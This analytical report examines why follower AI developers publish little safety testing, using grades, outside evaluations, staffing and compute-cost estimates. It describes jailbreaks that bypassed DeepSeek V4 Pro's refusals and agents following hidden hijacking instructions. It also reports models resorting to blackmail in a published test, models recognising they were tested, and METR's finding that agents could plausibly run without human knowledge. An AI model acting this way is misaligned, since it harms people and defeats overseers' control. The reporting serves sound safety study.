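| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

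Four companies had published no safety framework by June: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral. DeepSeek has since published its risk policy. Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last overall, even though the European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI. The experts noted that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI and at times dismissed them. This suggests that the leaders' disbelief in the risks explains at least part of the company's record, although leaders with no safety results to show also have a reason to say the risks are small.

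xAI had published a framework and some evaluations, but one expert saw "gaping holes" in the evaluations. They included no data on whether the model could do AI research, and the elicitation was weak. The framework named nobody who would decide what to do if a model crossed one of its thresholds, and no procedure linked the thresholds to decisions about release. Weak elicitation may come from inexperience. Naming a decision-maker requires no expertise at all, so that omission is much more likely to be a choice.

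Zhipu and Alibaba received nearly the same score, although Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba is one of China's largest technology groups. The grades therefore support the same conclusion as SemiAnalysis's count, that wealth alone doesn't make a company publish. The two sources aren't fully independent, because both rely mainly on public documents, and a company that tests its models without publishing the results does badly in both.

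The institute also sent every company a 35-question survey so they could fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu replied, and some of their answers concern safety teams. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, nor did xAI, which had answered every earlier edition. A survey like this might take an informed employee a few days, and since Zhipu answered it, Alibaba could have too.

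These grades deserve some caution. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence within an area. Some of that evidence concerns a company's opinions rather than its safety work, such as whether it had endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still disagree with that call. The institute also acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators through other channels. The record of which companies had published a framework doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and is the most useful part of the index for this question.

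### The leading companies' own gaps

The experts also found important omissions at the leading companies. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial for the flagship model in the index. Such a trial measures how much an AI model improves people's ability to cause harm, usually by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. Hardly any company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company before outsiders finished testing it. A follower that copied the leaders' documents would have these gaps too.

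By mid-2026, leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also diluted or dropped commitments in their earlier frameworks to pause if a model came close to certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protections.

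These four companies have more experienced safety staff than any follower, so a lack of capacity does not explain their retreat. They were apparently worried about falling behind less careful competitors. Followers feel the same pressure, often more strongly because they have less money and fewer loyal customers. The retreat also makes it easier for a follower to refuse when asked to promise more than the leaders do. But a company that refuses to promise a pause can still publish what its tests found. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind continued to publish detailed test results while they weakened their promises to pause.

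### Promises and what followed

Several of the developers had promised in writing to take steps they later omitted. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. The signatories promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

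A second set of commitments came in December 2024, when seventeen companies signed safety pledges drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams and be more open about what the models could and couldn't do. The pledges set no deadline for publishing a framework.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Signed in China | Safety framework published by June 2026 |
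|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes, with no named decision-maker |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No (published in December 2026) |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No |

Zhipu and Mistral were thus about sixteen months late with a document they had promised to publish within nine months. They had been told what was expected, and they could also have learned from published examples, including a Chinese one. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to a detailed framework that Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI. A company could have adapted that framework to its own models.

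A good framework commits a company to checking its models against thresholds, which requires the ability to run the necessary tests. Zhipu or Mistral might have held back a framework because it couldn't have kept that commitment. But either company could have published a short document saying which tests it could run, which it couldn't, and what it would do in the meantime. That would have been more useful to its customers than publishing nothing, and it would have shown potential helpers where to start.

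DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in the same month it launched V3, and a month later it released R1 without publishing a safety result. Its promise to be open about its models had no visible effect on its next launches. But the Chinese commitments are harder to check than the Seoul ones, because a company could set up a safety team and hire red teamers without anyone outside noticing.

The record on both sets of promises suggests that signing is a poor predictor of whether a company publishes. xAI, Meta, Zhipu and Mistral all signed in Seoul, but only xAI and Meta published frameworks. Alibaba never signed in Seoul but had a slightly better overall grade than xAI. No government could fine a company for breaking either promise, so a manager short of time before a launch would have had little reason to put a safety document ahead of anything a customer had asked for.

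### Documents that exist but are not public

Chinese companies write long safety documents, but they give them to the government. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes what a company must submit to register a generative AI service. The file includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, covering training data sources and the company's security measures, and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 risk categories. Companies also test the model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that it answers sensitive ones acceptably. Regulators have received more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek.

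A company that can write 100 pages for a regulator has people who can write a ten-page system card, so these filings rule out a lack of staff to write one as the reason it isn't published. But the filings mostly cover content-safety testing, so they are little evidence of whether the companies can run dangerous-capability evaluations. DeepSeek has also made fewer registrations (three) than it has released models, so it evidently doesn't register every version separately. Even the private filings may therefore not cover some of the releases that SemiAnalysis marked as undocumented.

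Private testing for dangerous capabilities is much harder to confirm. The LessWrong essay reports an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability evaluations before each new model but doesn't mention them. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs evaluations of the best current standard at less than one in five. DeepSeek might still run cruder tests that it would be embarrassed to publish. The claim is weak evidence because it is anonymous and the person reporting it doubts it, but nothing in DeepSeek's publications contradicts it.

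The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty in its grading, since its researchers often can't tell whether a company is bad at safety or bad at explaining what it does. DeepSeek's launch papers would look the same whether or not the anonymous claim is true. If it is true, DeepSeek has at least some capacity to test and has decided to hide the results. If it is false, the company may lack testers or may never have wanted any, and the papers don't show which.

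## What outside testers found in these models

Outsiders can test a developer's models whatever the developer publishes. In 2026, government institutes, safety organisations, a university and at least one person working alone did so. They concentrated on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which release their weights, so their results provide little evidence about xAI, Mistral or ByteDance.

### A known weakness in DeepSeek V4 Pro

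In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). It sent DeepSeek's own online service requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every time when asked plainly. FAR.AI then tried three jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), none of which required skill in machine learning. One took about 15 minutes and always worked. The others took 45 and 150 minutes and worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

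For comparison, a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half with ten attempts. The comparison is loose because Struppek and colleagues do not give the number of requests or results for other companies' models. But those omissions do not easily explain a gap between about half and nearly all.

The 15-minute jailbreak is the strongest evidence about the cause, because it had already been posted on social media for use against the older V3.2 and worked on V4 Pro unchanged. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release without any research, by keeping a list of published jailbreaks and running them all against each new model overnight. It either had no such routine or saw the result and released the model anyway. Fixing the weakness is harder than finding it, since a model trained to resist one jailbreak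 may still be vulnerable to a reworded version, but DeepSeek could at least have blocked the exact text on its own service.

DeepSeek probably gave V4 Pro some refusal training, since the model refuses every plain request, but it may have tested that training with the wrong tool. Ajay Agarwal, who publishes audits as Anzen Research, ran a standard set of 313 adversarial prompts on several models. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) gives V4 Pro a score of 0.032, where lower is safer, compared with 0.053 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.203 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that relied on this test alone would have thought V4 Pro's safeguards were excellent, but fifteen minutes of testing with a jailbreak from social media would have shown that they weren't.

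### Government tests of cyberattack ability

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, they gave the model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and asked it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished it in six or seven.

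The testers also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never used one to take full control of the program, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for attacks that were easy to detect, so real companies would be harder to break into. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help once it had initial access.

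K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned, four days after the assessment. The decision is defensible, because K3 was well behind models already on sale. Better refusals would have done little to stop people who could train them out of the downloaded weights, but they would still have protected Moonshot's own online service. By late October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* had run a headline saying that Kimi had curbed cyber offence, so the company could apparently do something about the problem within about three months.

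Moonshot was already filtering other requests. In August, Agarwal sent K3 a standard set of biology questions through Moonshot's service and got empty answers to 93% of them. The service also blocked 70% of a separate set of harmless prompts, while K3 refused only 4% of them when run from the downloaded weights. Moonshot's filter was crude, which suggests haste or inexperience more than indifference.

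GLM-5.2 had a similar gap in its safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it worked through ten tasks that involved writing attack code without refusing. Zhipu may not have tested refusals in long tasks with tools, or it may have allowed such work on purpose, because security engineers write attack code to check their own systems.

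In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers operate for the public, but ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a person who downloads them would. This is a realistic comparison of what a criminal could use, but a poorer one of the developers' skill, because part of the difference comes from the decision to release weights, regardless of how much effort went into the models' own refusals.

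Outside tests also correct for a developer's choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag, using a list of tests it had fixed in advance, some of them not public. A developer that chose its own safety tests could get overly favorable results in the same way, even unintentionally.

### Why Zhipu's model did better than DeepSeek's

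DeepSeek's models have done badly in tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. In 2026, it tried 31 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also appeared to withstand more rounds of newly devised attacks than other open models, but fewer than American models. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American models.

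GLM-5.2 also came out ahead in a second test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical paper from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, reports safety tests of the university's own new model and three Chinese models. The researchers gave each model the same tools and 311 tasks on isolated machines, of which 254 were malicious and 57 were harmless. AI graders read nearly all the records of what each model did, and people graded 20 of the malicious tasks.

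| Model | Malicious tasks fully refused | Malicious tasks with no usable help given | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 62.2% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.5% | 65.4% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.6% | 58.7% | 86.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 46.9% | 58.3% | 86.0% |

Each model tried each task once. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it could have produced the smaller gap between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers published a result that ranked their own model last, although they had an interest in making it look good.

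Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all Chinese start-ups that work under the same rules and can read the same research, so Zhipu's lead in two separate tests points to differences in priorities or skill. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 wrongly refused only one of 57 harmless tasks, so the lead doesn't seem to come from excessive caution. It did complete fewer of those tasks than Kimi K3, 44 compared with 51.

GLM-5.2 had the best results of any Chinese model in these tests, but CAISI notes that Zhipu had published no results of its own for the model on cyberattack ability, hijacking or safeguards. Customers therefore had no figures from Zhipu showing how well it performed in these areas. Zhipu had probably done safety work that it didn't document, although it may have trained the safeguards without ever measuring them.

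Moonshot seems to put more effort into the behaviour that Chinese rules cover. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If Moonshot's staff trained the model to behave that way, they could also have trained it to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, since the method is much the same. But some of the censorship may have come from Chinese training text that censors had already shaped, in which case that part needed little deliberate work.

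### Progress on misuse but not on loss of control

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeatedly tests models from 15 developers for four kinds of risk. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop it. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on one measure of safeguards, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

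This pattern could arise because methods for limiting misuse are more settled than methods for preventing loss of control. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 study from a research institute, describes five ways to limit misuse: removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring use, restricting access, and testing before release. Followers can copy these from published work, though monitoring and access limits don't work on downloaded weights. They have less to copy for loss of control, where methods are less settled even at the leading companies. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning sign for this risk, and in 2025 only four of the models it tested scored above 80 for honesty, while 30% scored below 50.

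Incentives could produce the same pattern. A chatbot that gives bomb-making advice immediately embarrasses its developer, and refusal training also helps models pass the content-safety tests that Chinese rules require. But customers rarely notice that an agent would deceive them under unusual pressure, and some may prefer an agent that doesn't stop to ask permission.

One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether any developer has solved a problem that others still have. Agarwal ran a well-known test that gives a model an opportunity to blackmail someone. In his comparison runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never behaved harmfully, while GPT-4o behaved harmfully in 13% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98%. Lynch and colleagues had published the test by October 2025, about half a year before V4 Pro came out, so DeepSeek could have run it. On this evidence, Anthropic had dealt with a published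 problem that DeepSeek had not.

But Claude Sonnet 4.6's output also mentioned being in a test in 61% of runs, compared with 1% for V4 Pro. Anthropic's model may have behaved well partly because it recognised a famous scenario. Kimi K3's output mentioned being tested in all 100 runs that Agarwal read himself, and about half of those records mentioned Anthropic, whose researchers devised the test. A company that uses published tests for loss of control may therefore learn little about what its model would do in real use. Developers have yet to find methods that work for measuring or correcting this behaviour, so followers' neglect can't fully explain the lack of progress.

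Concordia launched a new version of its platform in July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from the new version's methods. Risk can also grow while safeguards improve, if the models' abilities grow faster.

### What a basic evaluation costs

Most of these tests needed few people and little time. The FAR.AI study has three authors, and their three jailbreaks took three and a half hours of work in total. Agarwal published his audit alone, two weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights. The two governments published their first results on K3 a week after its launch, and CAISI took 22 days for its longer report on GLM-5.2. *K2-Horizon* credits 20 people with all of the model's evaluation, including safety, and most of them also worked on other parts of the project.

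Computing costs are small too. For the chat part of its safety tests, the K2-Horizon team collected 16,458 answers from each model. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers price a model's output), they would cost less than $300 at the $3.48 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro. The simulated network attack uses up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, which would cost at most about $3,500 at the same price.

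Staff would cost far more than computing. If a developer assigned four engineers to a basic evaluation for six weeks, and each cost the company $300,000 a year, their time would cost about $140,000. Another $20,000 or so should cover computing, AI graders and repeated runs. The total of about $160,000 is less than 1% of the $25 million that Scott Alexander estimated for a leading company's testing programme. The salaries and the six weeks are assumptions, but even three times the total would be a minor expense for a company that trains models of this size.

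A lab of 300 people could therefore have done most of what these outsiders did. Four engineers are just over 1% of its staff, and they could prepare the tests while their colleagues were still training the model, so only the final runs would delay the launch. The engineers would also know the model better than outsiders do. For example, CAISI had to use a prompt that Zhipu recommended for mathematics tests, because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

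The outside testers' short timetables leave out years of preparation. Experts had built the simulated network beforehand, and FAR.AI's testers knew from experience what to try. A lab running its first evaluation would be slower and miss more. But many of the tests were public, and good examples were available. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, but *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, April 2026) gave it an example for its own tests three months before it launched K3. Chinese developers also had a domestic example in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which Shanghai AI Lab assessed the risks of leading models.

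Besides funding, testers need continued access to the models they use. OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use after he ran biology questions through its models. Many testers use American models to grade answers, and a Chinese lab that did so could lose access to its grader during an evaluation.

### What the cheaper tests leave out

None of these outside testers ran a human uplift trial. Even the leading companies had skipped that step for the models in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. Such a trial can take months and needs supervision and ethical approval.

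The biology tests were also shallow. CAISI recorded whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Agarwal used multiple-choice questions, on which K3 scored 88.9% and GPT-4o 85.0%, but a model can do well on such a test without being able to help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The K2-Horizon researchers left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as deception. A small lab could honestly say it lacks the capacity for this kind of testing, because four software engineers couldn't fill the gap in six weeks.

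Elicitation was usually weak as well. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although anyone with the weights could remove them. The K2-Horizon researchers tried each prompt once and note that a persistent attacker would probably do better. Agarwal's results for K3 also depended heavily on the set-up. Through Moonshot's service, with step-by-step reasoning on, K3 resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs. On another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter, it did so in 22% to 26%. He changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so these figures don't show which one caused the difference. A more experienced team would have varied them separately, which would have taken a few hundred more runs.

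Outsiders can't assess some risks without the developer's help, including risks from what its unreleased models do inside the company. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this in early 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. To reach that conclusion, METR also needed private information about how the companies used their models. Downloaded weights don't contain this information, so an outsider studying DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to ask the company for it.

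## Staff, money and computing power for safety work

Four engineers could run a basic evaluation in about six weeks, so a fast follower needs few people and little money to begin. AI companies seldom publish the size of their safety teams, so it is harder to establish whether a follower has the staff and money to spare. The evidence comes from job postings, author lists, a survey and news reports about new departments.

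### What job postings can measure

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Wu, Denain and Ho collected the postings from the companies' careers sites and used a snapshot from 23 June 2026 for their figures on experience. They also recorded whether each company was hiring in eight areas, which included coding, robotics, voice and role-play but not safety. The study doesn't report what share of the postings concerned safety or alignment, and finding out would require sorting the same postings again.

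A recount of vacancies would still be an incomplete measure of safety staffing. Vacancies show where a company wants more people, and Epoch AI cautions that a company with no posting in an area may already have a team working on it. If a company forms a team from its existing staff, that team never appears in the count. One posting may also lead to several hires. At DeepSeek, which had 47 vacancies, one safety posting would have been 2% of the total, so small differences between companies would mean little.

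In the study, American labs asked applicants for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese labs for 1.6, or 3.4 counting only the postings that gave a figure. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles were for students and recent graduates. A good graduate can learn within weeks to run published tests. But safety work also needs people who can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work or persuade a founder to delay a launch, and few graduates can do either.

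The postings also suggest which customers each company has to please. Most of Zhipu's sales and marketing vacancies were for selling to other businesses, and some listed government institutions and state-owned energy and finance companies as target customers. Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on its customers' own infrastructure. A bank that lets an agent read its internal email has good reason to ask about hijacking, which may be why GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie, whose users are more likely to complain about an offensive reply. DeepSeek had only one sales vacancy, so it may have few customers asking about either problem.

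### ByteDance's two departments

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin and Seed, the company's AI research unit. According to TechNode, a news site about Chinese technology, the department grew out of a data team set up in 2023. Its staff find, generate and clean training data, set standards for it and check its quality. Apart from the department's name, the report mentions hardly anything that would count as safety work, so judging ByteDance's safety capacity by its organisation chart would have overstated it. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, experience more useful for testing content safety than for testing whether a model can break into a network.

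The department that Seed announced in October is much closer to what Anthropic or OpenAI would call a safety team. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes an internal email that the Chinese newspaper The Paper obtained. The new Model-Alignment & Preparedness department would work to keep AI agents within their authorised limits and prevent risks from models with advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It would "continue" investing in safety assessments, alignment training and risk monitoring, so ByteDance was apparently doing some of this already.

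TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) describes a department that would take in members of an existing Responsible AI team and some people from the Chat team. Yan Lin would lead it and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed.

A day after the email became public, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) lists their main tasks:

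- safety training at each stage of a model's development
- automated searches for vulnerabilities
- tools for monitoring and explaining a model's behaviour
- test environments for agents
- preparation for emerging risks

Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what its model-building teams receive, and said it would seek independent testing. Ten recruits are very few for a company of ByteDance's size, but if Seed keeps its promise about computing power, each will be unusually well equipped.

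A lack of money can't explain why ByteDance waited, because it could have paid for ten researchers in any year since it founded Seed in 2023. A shortage of specialists in China can't have been decisive either, because ByteDance could recruit in California, within reach of the staff of every leading American lab. Seed wrote in its advertisement that safety and alignment would determine whether models could be deployed at scale. This commercial reason for hiring became stronger as ByteDance began building agents that act on users' behalf.

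### Safety teams by number and by share

Zhipu is one of the few followers to have given a figure for its safety staff. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that detect harmful requests. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term research, which the survey also covered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each named several safety teams but didn't say how many people worked in them, so readers can't use the survey to compare Zhipu's share of safety staff with theirs.

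The Paper called ByteDance's department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. Zhipu's centre is older, but the claim may still be right if it refers to a department that also covers alignment and severe risks.

Caixin Global's *China's AI hiring boom belies a struggling job market* (2026) gives approximate staff totals for three of the start-ups. The last column of the table shows what percentage of each company's staff a team of ten would be.

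| Developer | Total staff | Known safety staff | Ten people as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | More than 1,000 | More than 10 | About 1% |
| MiniMax | More than 400 | Unknown | About 2.5% |
| Moonshot | About 300 | Unknown | About 3% |
| DeepSeek | About 300, unconfirmed | Unknown | About 3% |
| ByteDance | Tens of thousands | Ten vacancies plus transferred staff | Less than 0.1% |

For a basic evaluation, the number of safety staff matters more than their share of the workforce. A simulated company network takes as much work to build at Moonshot as at ByteDance, so a small company needs a larger share of its staff to run the same tests. This puts start-ups at a disadvantage, but a modest one when four engineers are enough. Zhipu has more than twice that many people working on safety, so the size of its team is not a good excuse for the results missing from GLM-5.2's launch.

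A safety team's workload depends on how often the company releases models. SemiAnalysis counted 238 releases by Alibaba, or about one every nine days. Many were variants, but ten people still could not examine each one thoroughly. A large company therefore needs either a bigger safety team than a start-up or a rule for deciding which releases to test fully.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Because xAI can hire from the same pool as the leading American companies, this is the clearest case of a missing team reflecting a company's priorities.

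### DeepSeek's people and money

The best information about DeepSeek's staff comes from its own papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, identified 223 contributors to five papers that the company released between January 2024 and February 2025. Zegart and Johnston looked up 211 of them in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic research, to find where they had studied and worked and how often other researchers cited them. More than half of those with a known work history had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions.

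DeepSeek's contributors had research experience. Their median citation count was 249, compared with 338 for the 265 people whom OpenAI credited on the system card for its o1 model. On the h-index, which rewards a steady record of cited papers, DeepSeek's median was slightly higher, at 7 against 6. The catalogue may have confused some contributors with people of the same name, since it lists a few as having worked at an American children's hospital or a drug company. Such errors would distort the averages but should affect the medians less.

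DeepSeek had plenty of research talent, but the five papers contain no evidence that it assigned any to safety. The V3 paper lists 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance. None of the papers has a category for safety. Some of the researchers may still have worked on it, since the R1 paper only separates core contributors from the rest.

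The first paper credits a compliance team of seven, presumably because a company that offers a chatbot in China has to deal with regulators. That is almost twice as many people as a basic evaluation needs. DeepSeek was a much smaller company then, but it could evidently set up a small specialised team when it thought it needed one.

A shortage of money is an even weaker explanation after the summer of 2026. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), including 30 billion from large institutional investors, among them the Chinese government. Caixin Global treats a salary of a million yuan as high for an AI job. Ten safety researchers at twice that salary would cost DeepSeek 20 million yuan a year, so a decade of their pay would take 0.4% of the new money. A $25 million testing programme,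 the size Scott Alexander estimated for a leading American company, would take about the same share.

The funding round came half a year after V3.2, so it isn't evidence of what DeepSeek could afford earlier. But High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, was already supporting the company, and the basic evaluation would have cost about $160,000.

The time of a dozen or so key engineers is a more plausible constraint, even at a company with several hundred employees and billions of dollars. Only 31 people contributed to all five papers, and DeepSeek named just 18 core contributors to R1. These groups probably include the engineers who know best how to get a model to show its full ability. Assigning two of them to a safety test for six weeks would add little in salaries but might delay the next model.

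New funding eases this shortage slowly. TMTPost's *DeepSeek 告别小而美* reports that DeepSeek planned to double its staff after the funding round. If it does, the same core group of experienced engineers will have to train the newcomers and may have less time for safety testing in the first year than before, which is a fair reason for a short delay.

Attention to safety also depends on what the person in charge asks for. ETO notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the funding round himself and kept full voting control. Outside shareholders therefore could not outvote him on whether to delay a release for testing. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

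### How much computing power a basic evaluation needs

Chinese developers have far fewer AI chips than American developers. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Several people there argued that American export restrictions make AI less safe, because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing.

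People at Chinese labs have a reason to make this argument, since they want the restrictions lifted, but it could still be true. Whether it is true depends on how much of a developer's computing budget the tests would use. The following estimate adds the costs of the chat questions and the simulated network attack, at DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, to the roughly $1,000 per target that Epoch AI spent having Zhipu's GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser.

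| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chat safety questions | 16,458 answers of 5,000 tokens each | $300 |
| Simulated network attack | Ten attempts of 100 million tokens each | $3,500 |
| Browser attacks | Six targets at $1,000 each | $6,000 |
| One pass through all three | Sum of the above | $9,800 |
| Better elicitation | Five combinations of prompts and tools | $49,000 |
| Testing during development | Three versions of the model | $147,000 |
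| Training a version that doesn't refuse | A guess | $50,000 |
| Total | | About $200,000 |

The total is ten times the $20,000 in computing that a minimal evaluation would need, because it allows for much more thorough elicitation and for tests before the model is finished. It excludes most biological testing, where specialists' time costs more than computing.

According to Zegart and Johnston, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, which covered only the final training run. They report that outside experts estimated the true computing costs at closer to half a billion dollars.

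share = cost of evaluation ÷ cost of training

The evaluation would take 3.3% of the lower figure and 0.04% of the higher one. If the final run lasted two months, 3.3% would equal two days on the same chips. The higher figure is the fairer comparison, since a developer also has to pay for experiments and failed runs before it has a model to test. V3 dates from late 2024, and newer models are larger, so they would cost more to train and test. If every item in the table cost five times as much, the evaluation would still take 0.2% of the higher figure.

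Chip scarcity doesn't change these shares much, because it raises the price of training as well as testing. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power would train smaller models or train them for less time, and it could test them for a similar fraction of its budget. Fixed costs take a larger share of the budget at the poorest labs, but no company within months of the frontier is that poor.

Testing also needs fewer of the scarcest chips. It consists mostly of running a finished model, and Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training. A safety team could therefore do much of its work on Huawei chips while the Nvidia chips trained the next model. It would have to share the Huawei chips with paying customers, but it could run the longer tests at night, when demand is lower.

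Developers find computing power for tests they care about, as DeepSeek did to raise V3.2's score on the informatics olympiad. Scarcity can't explain why a company launches a model without results from cyberattack tests. The scarcity argument is stronger for safety research, where a team may need to train many versions of a model to find out why it deceives people, and for safety training, which can require long additional runs. Seed has promised safety work computing power on the scale of its model-building teams, which suggests that some of this work needs more than $200,000 worth.

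### The supply of safety researchers in China

China has had a safety research community for some time. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months. Eleven research groups produced a substantial share of them. The topics included the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and tests for power-seeking.

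About 90 papers came out in those six months. Assuming that each had five authors and that half the names were repeats, about 225 people had worked on at least one. Half that number would be enough to give each of the eleven developers in this comparison, including Meta and xAI, a team of ten. Many of these people were students or had no wish to leave a university, but even in 2024 China probably had enough researchers with relevant experience to staff basic evaluations at every large lab.

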